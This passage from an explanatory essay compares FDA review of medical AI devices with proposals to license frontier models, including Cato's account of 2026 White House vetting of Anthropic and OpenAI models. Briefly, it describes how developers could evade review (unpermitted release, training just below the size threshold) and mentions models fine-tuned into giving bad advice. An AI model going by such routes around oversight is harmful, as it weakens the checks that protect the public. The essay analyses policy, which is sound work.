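How much evidence FDA wanted would depend on how much the device does on its own and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer could be. A program that shows a doctor a risk score would need less evidence than one that changes a patient's treatment on its own. FDA also asks whether advice to patients is riskier than advice to professionals.

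Doctors are an imperfect comparison. A doctor's licence also covers many tasks that no examiner tested, but examiners know a lot about how human abilities go together, and a new doctor spends years under supervision. With AI models, the answer format alone can make the difference between passing and failing, so the second stage is essential. The method used in that stage matters too. The chatbots in the Oxford study would have done well on old patient records, because the trouble began when ordinary people had to use them.

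FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale if companies do more monitoring afterwards. Companies might periodically repeat the benchmarks and have clinicians review a sample of the answers. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that they may have to monitor both their own product and the underlying general-purpose model, which another company may change. This arrangement would be reasonable if companies did the monitoring, but drug companies have often failed to complete the follow-up studies they promised.

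The discussion paper is not a policy, and FDA says it creates no requirements. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that a draft guidance on generative AI is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. RAPS also reports that a senator has released a draft bill that would give FDA new powers over AI.

### Approving the model itself

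All of these methods start with a product with a medical purpose, so they may not apply to the general chatbot that answered the woman with chest pain. Some researchers propose that regulators approve general-purpose models before anyone can use them.

In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, used the FDA as a template for regulating the most capable AI models. Developers would have to show that their models are safe, and regulators and independent evaluators could examine the models directly. Checks would continue from development through to use, and developers' fees would help pay for them.

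*Certified Safe* (2024) gives a more detailed plan that covers only the largest AI projects. A developer would need permission to begin a large training run and again to release the finished model, and regulators would keep monitoring the model after release. Requiring permission before training is stricter than drug regulation, which lets a chemist make a new molecule without asking FDA. The plan requires it because a sufficiently dangerous model might do harm before its release.

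The plan has difficulties, which its author acknowledges. People have not agreed on what a model must do to pass, and model tests are not yet reliable. A regulator would also need a quick way to approve obviously safe models. A developer could evade the system by releasing a model without permission or by keeping a training run just below the size that triggers review.

The AI Now Institute argued in 2024 that the drug model fits applications better than base models, the general systems on which companies build their products. Without knowing which disease a patient has, FDA can check that Exemplin tablets are pure and not poisonous, but it can't judge whether their benefits outweigh their risks. Likewise, a regulator could test whether a base model helps people make weapons, but not whether it is good enough at everything users might ask it to do. A base model can also be changed after approval,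 and an approval of the original GPT-4o would have been little guide to the copies that researchers fine-tuned on bad advice.

Approving applications has the opposite weakness. If the woman asks a general chatbot about her chest pain, there may be no application to approve. A company could also avoid review by withdrawing its medical product and letting people ask the same questions in the ordinary chat, where most early users of ChatGPT Health were already asking them.

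### Frontier models and the White House

In 2026 the United States began vetting frontier models without passing a law for approving them. The fullest criticism comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that opposes approval in advance, so its account of the events may be one-sided.

According to Cato, an executive order set up a voluntary process for evaluating frontier models and stated that it was not a licensing system. Anthropic then expanded access to its Fable and Mythos models. The White House responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut the models down. Fable returned weeks later, after private talks between the company and the government, with new restrictions on what it would do. OpenAI also delayed the wide release of its GPT-5.6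 model, reportedly at the White House's request.

Cato calls the result a licensing system in disguise. It says the public never learned what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe, and that a company had no clear way to appeal. It also expects any agency with power over model releases to favour large companies and punish the government's political opponents. The danger of political punishment is greater for AI than for most products, because people use AI to write and publish.

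Cato also dislikes FDA's process, which it considers much too slow for AI. But it concedes that FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, within powers that Congress has defined. Cato wants Congress to set clear rules for AI that apply only to significant risks and limit what officials can do.

The complaint about missing criteria is the most convincing part of Cato's case. Exemplin's maker can plan a trial because it knows roughly what FDA will accept, whereas an AI developer that doesn't know the standard for approval can't tell which evidence to collect. Cato's fear of political interference is also reasonable, but it supports published standards and appeals at least as much as it counts against approval. Many tests of a model take only hours, so the speed of AI development doesn't show that every form of review is too slow.

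The government and the developers pay for this vetting, and a company can in theory avoid it by declining to take part, though Cato thinks few would dare. The release of a more capable model triggers the vetting, which examines the danger that the model poses. A hospital that wants to use Fable to check prescriptions can learn almost nothing about how many dangerous drug combinations Fable would miss from the government's decision.
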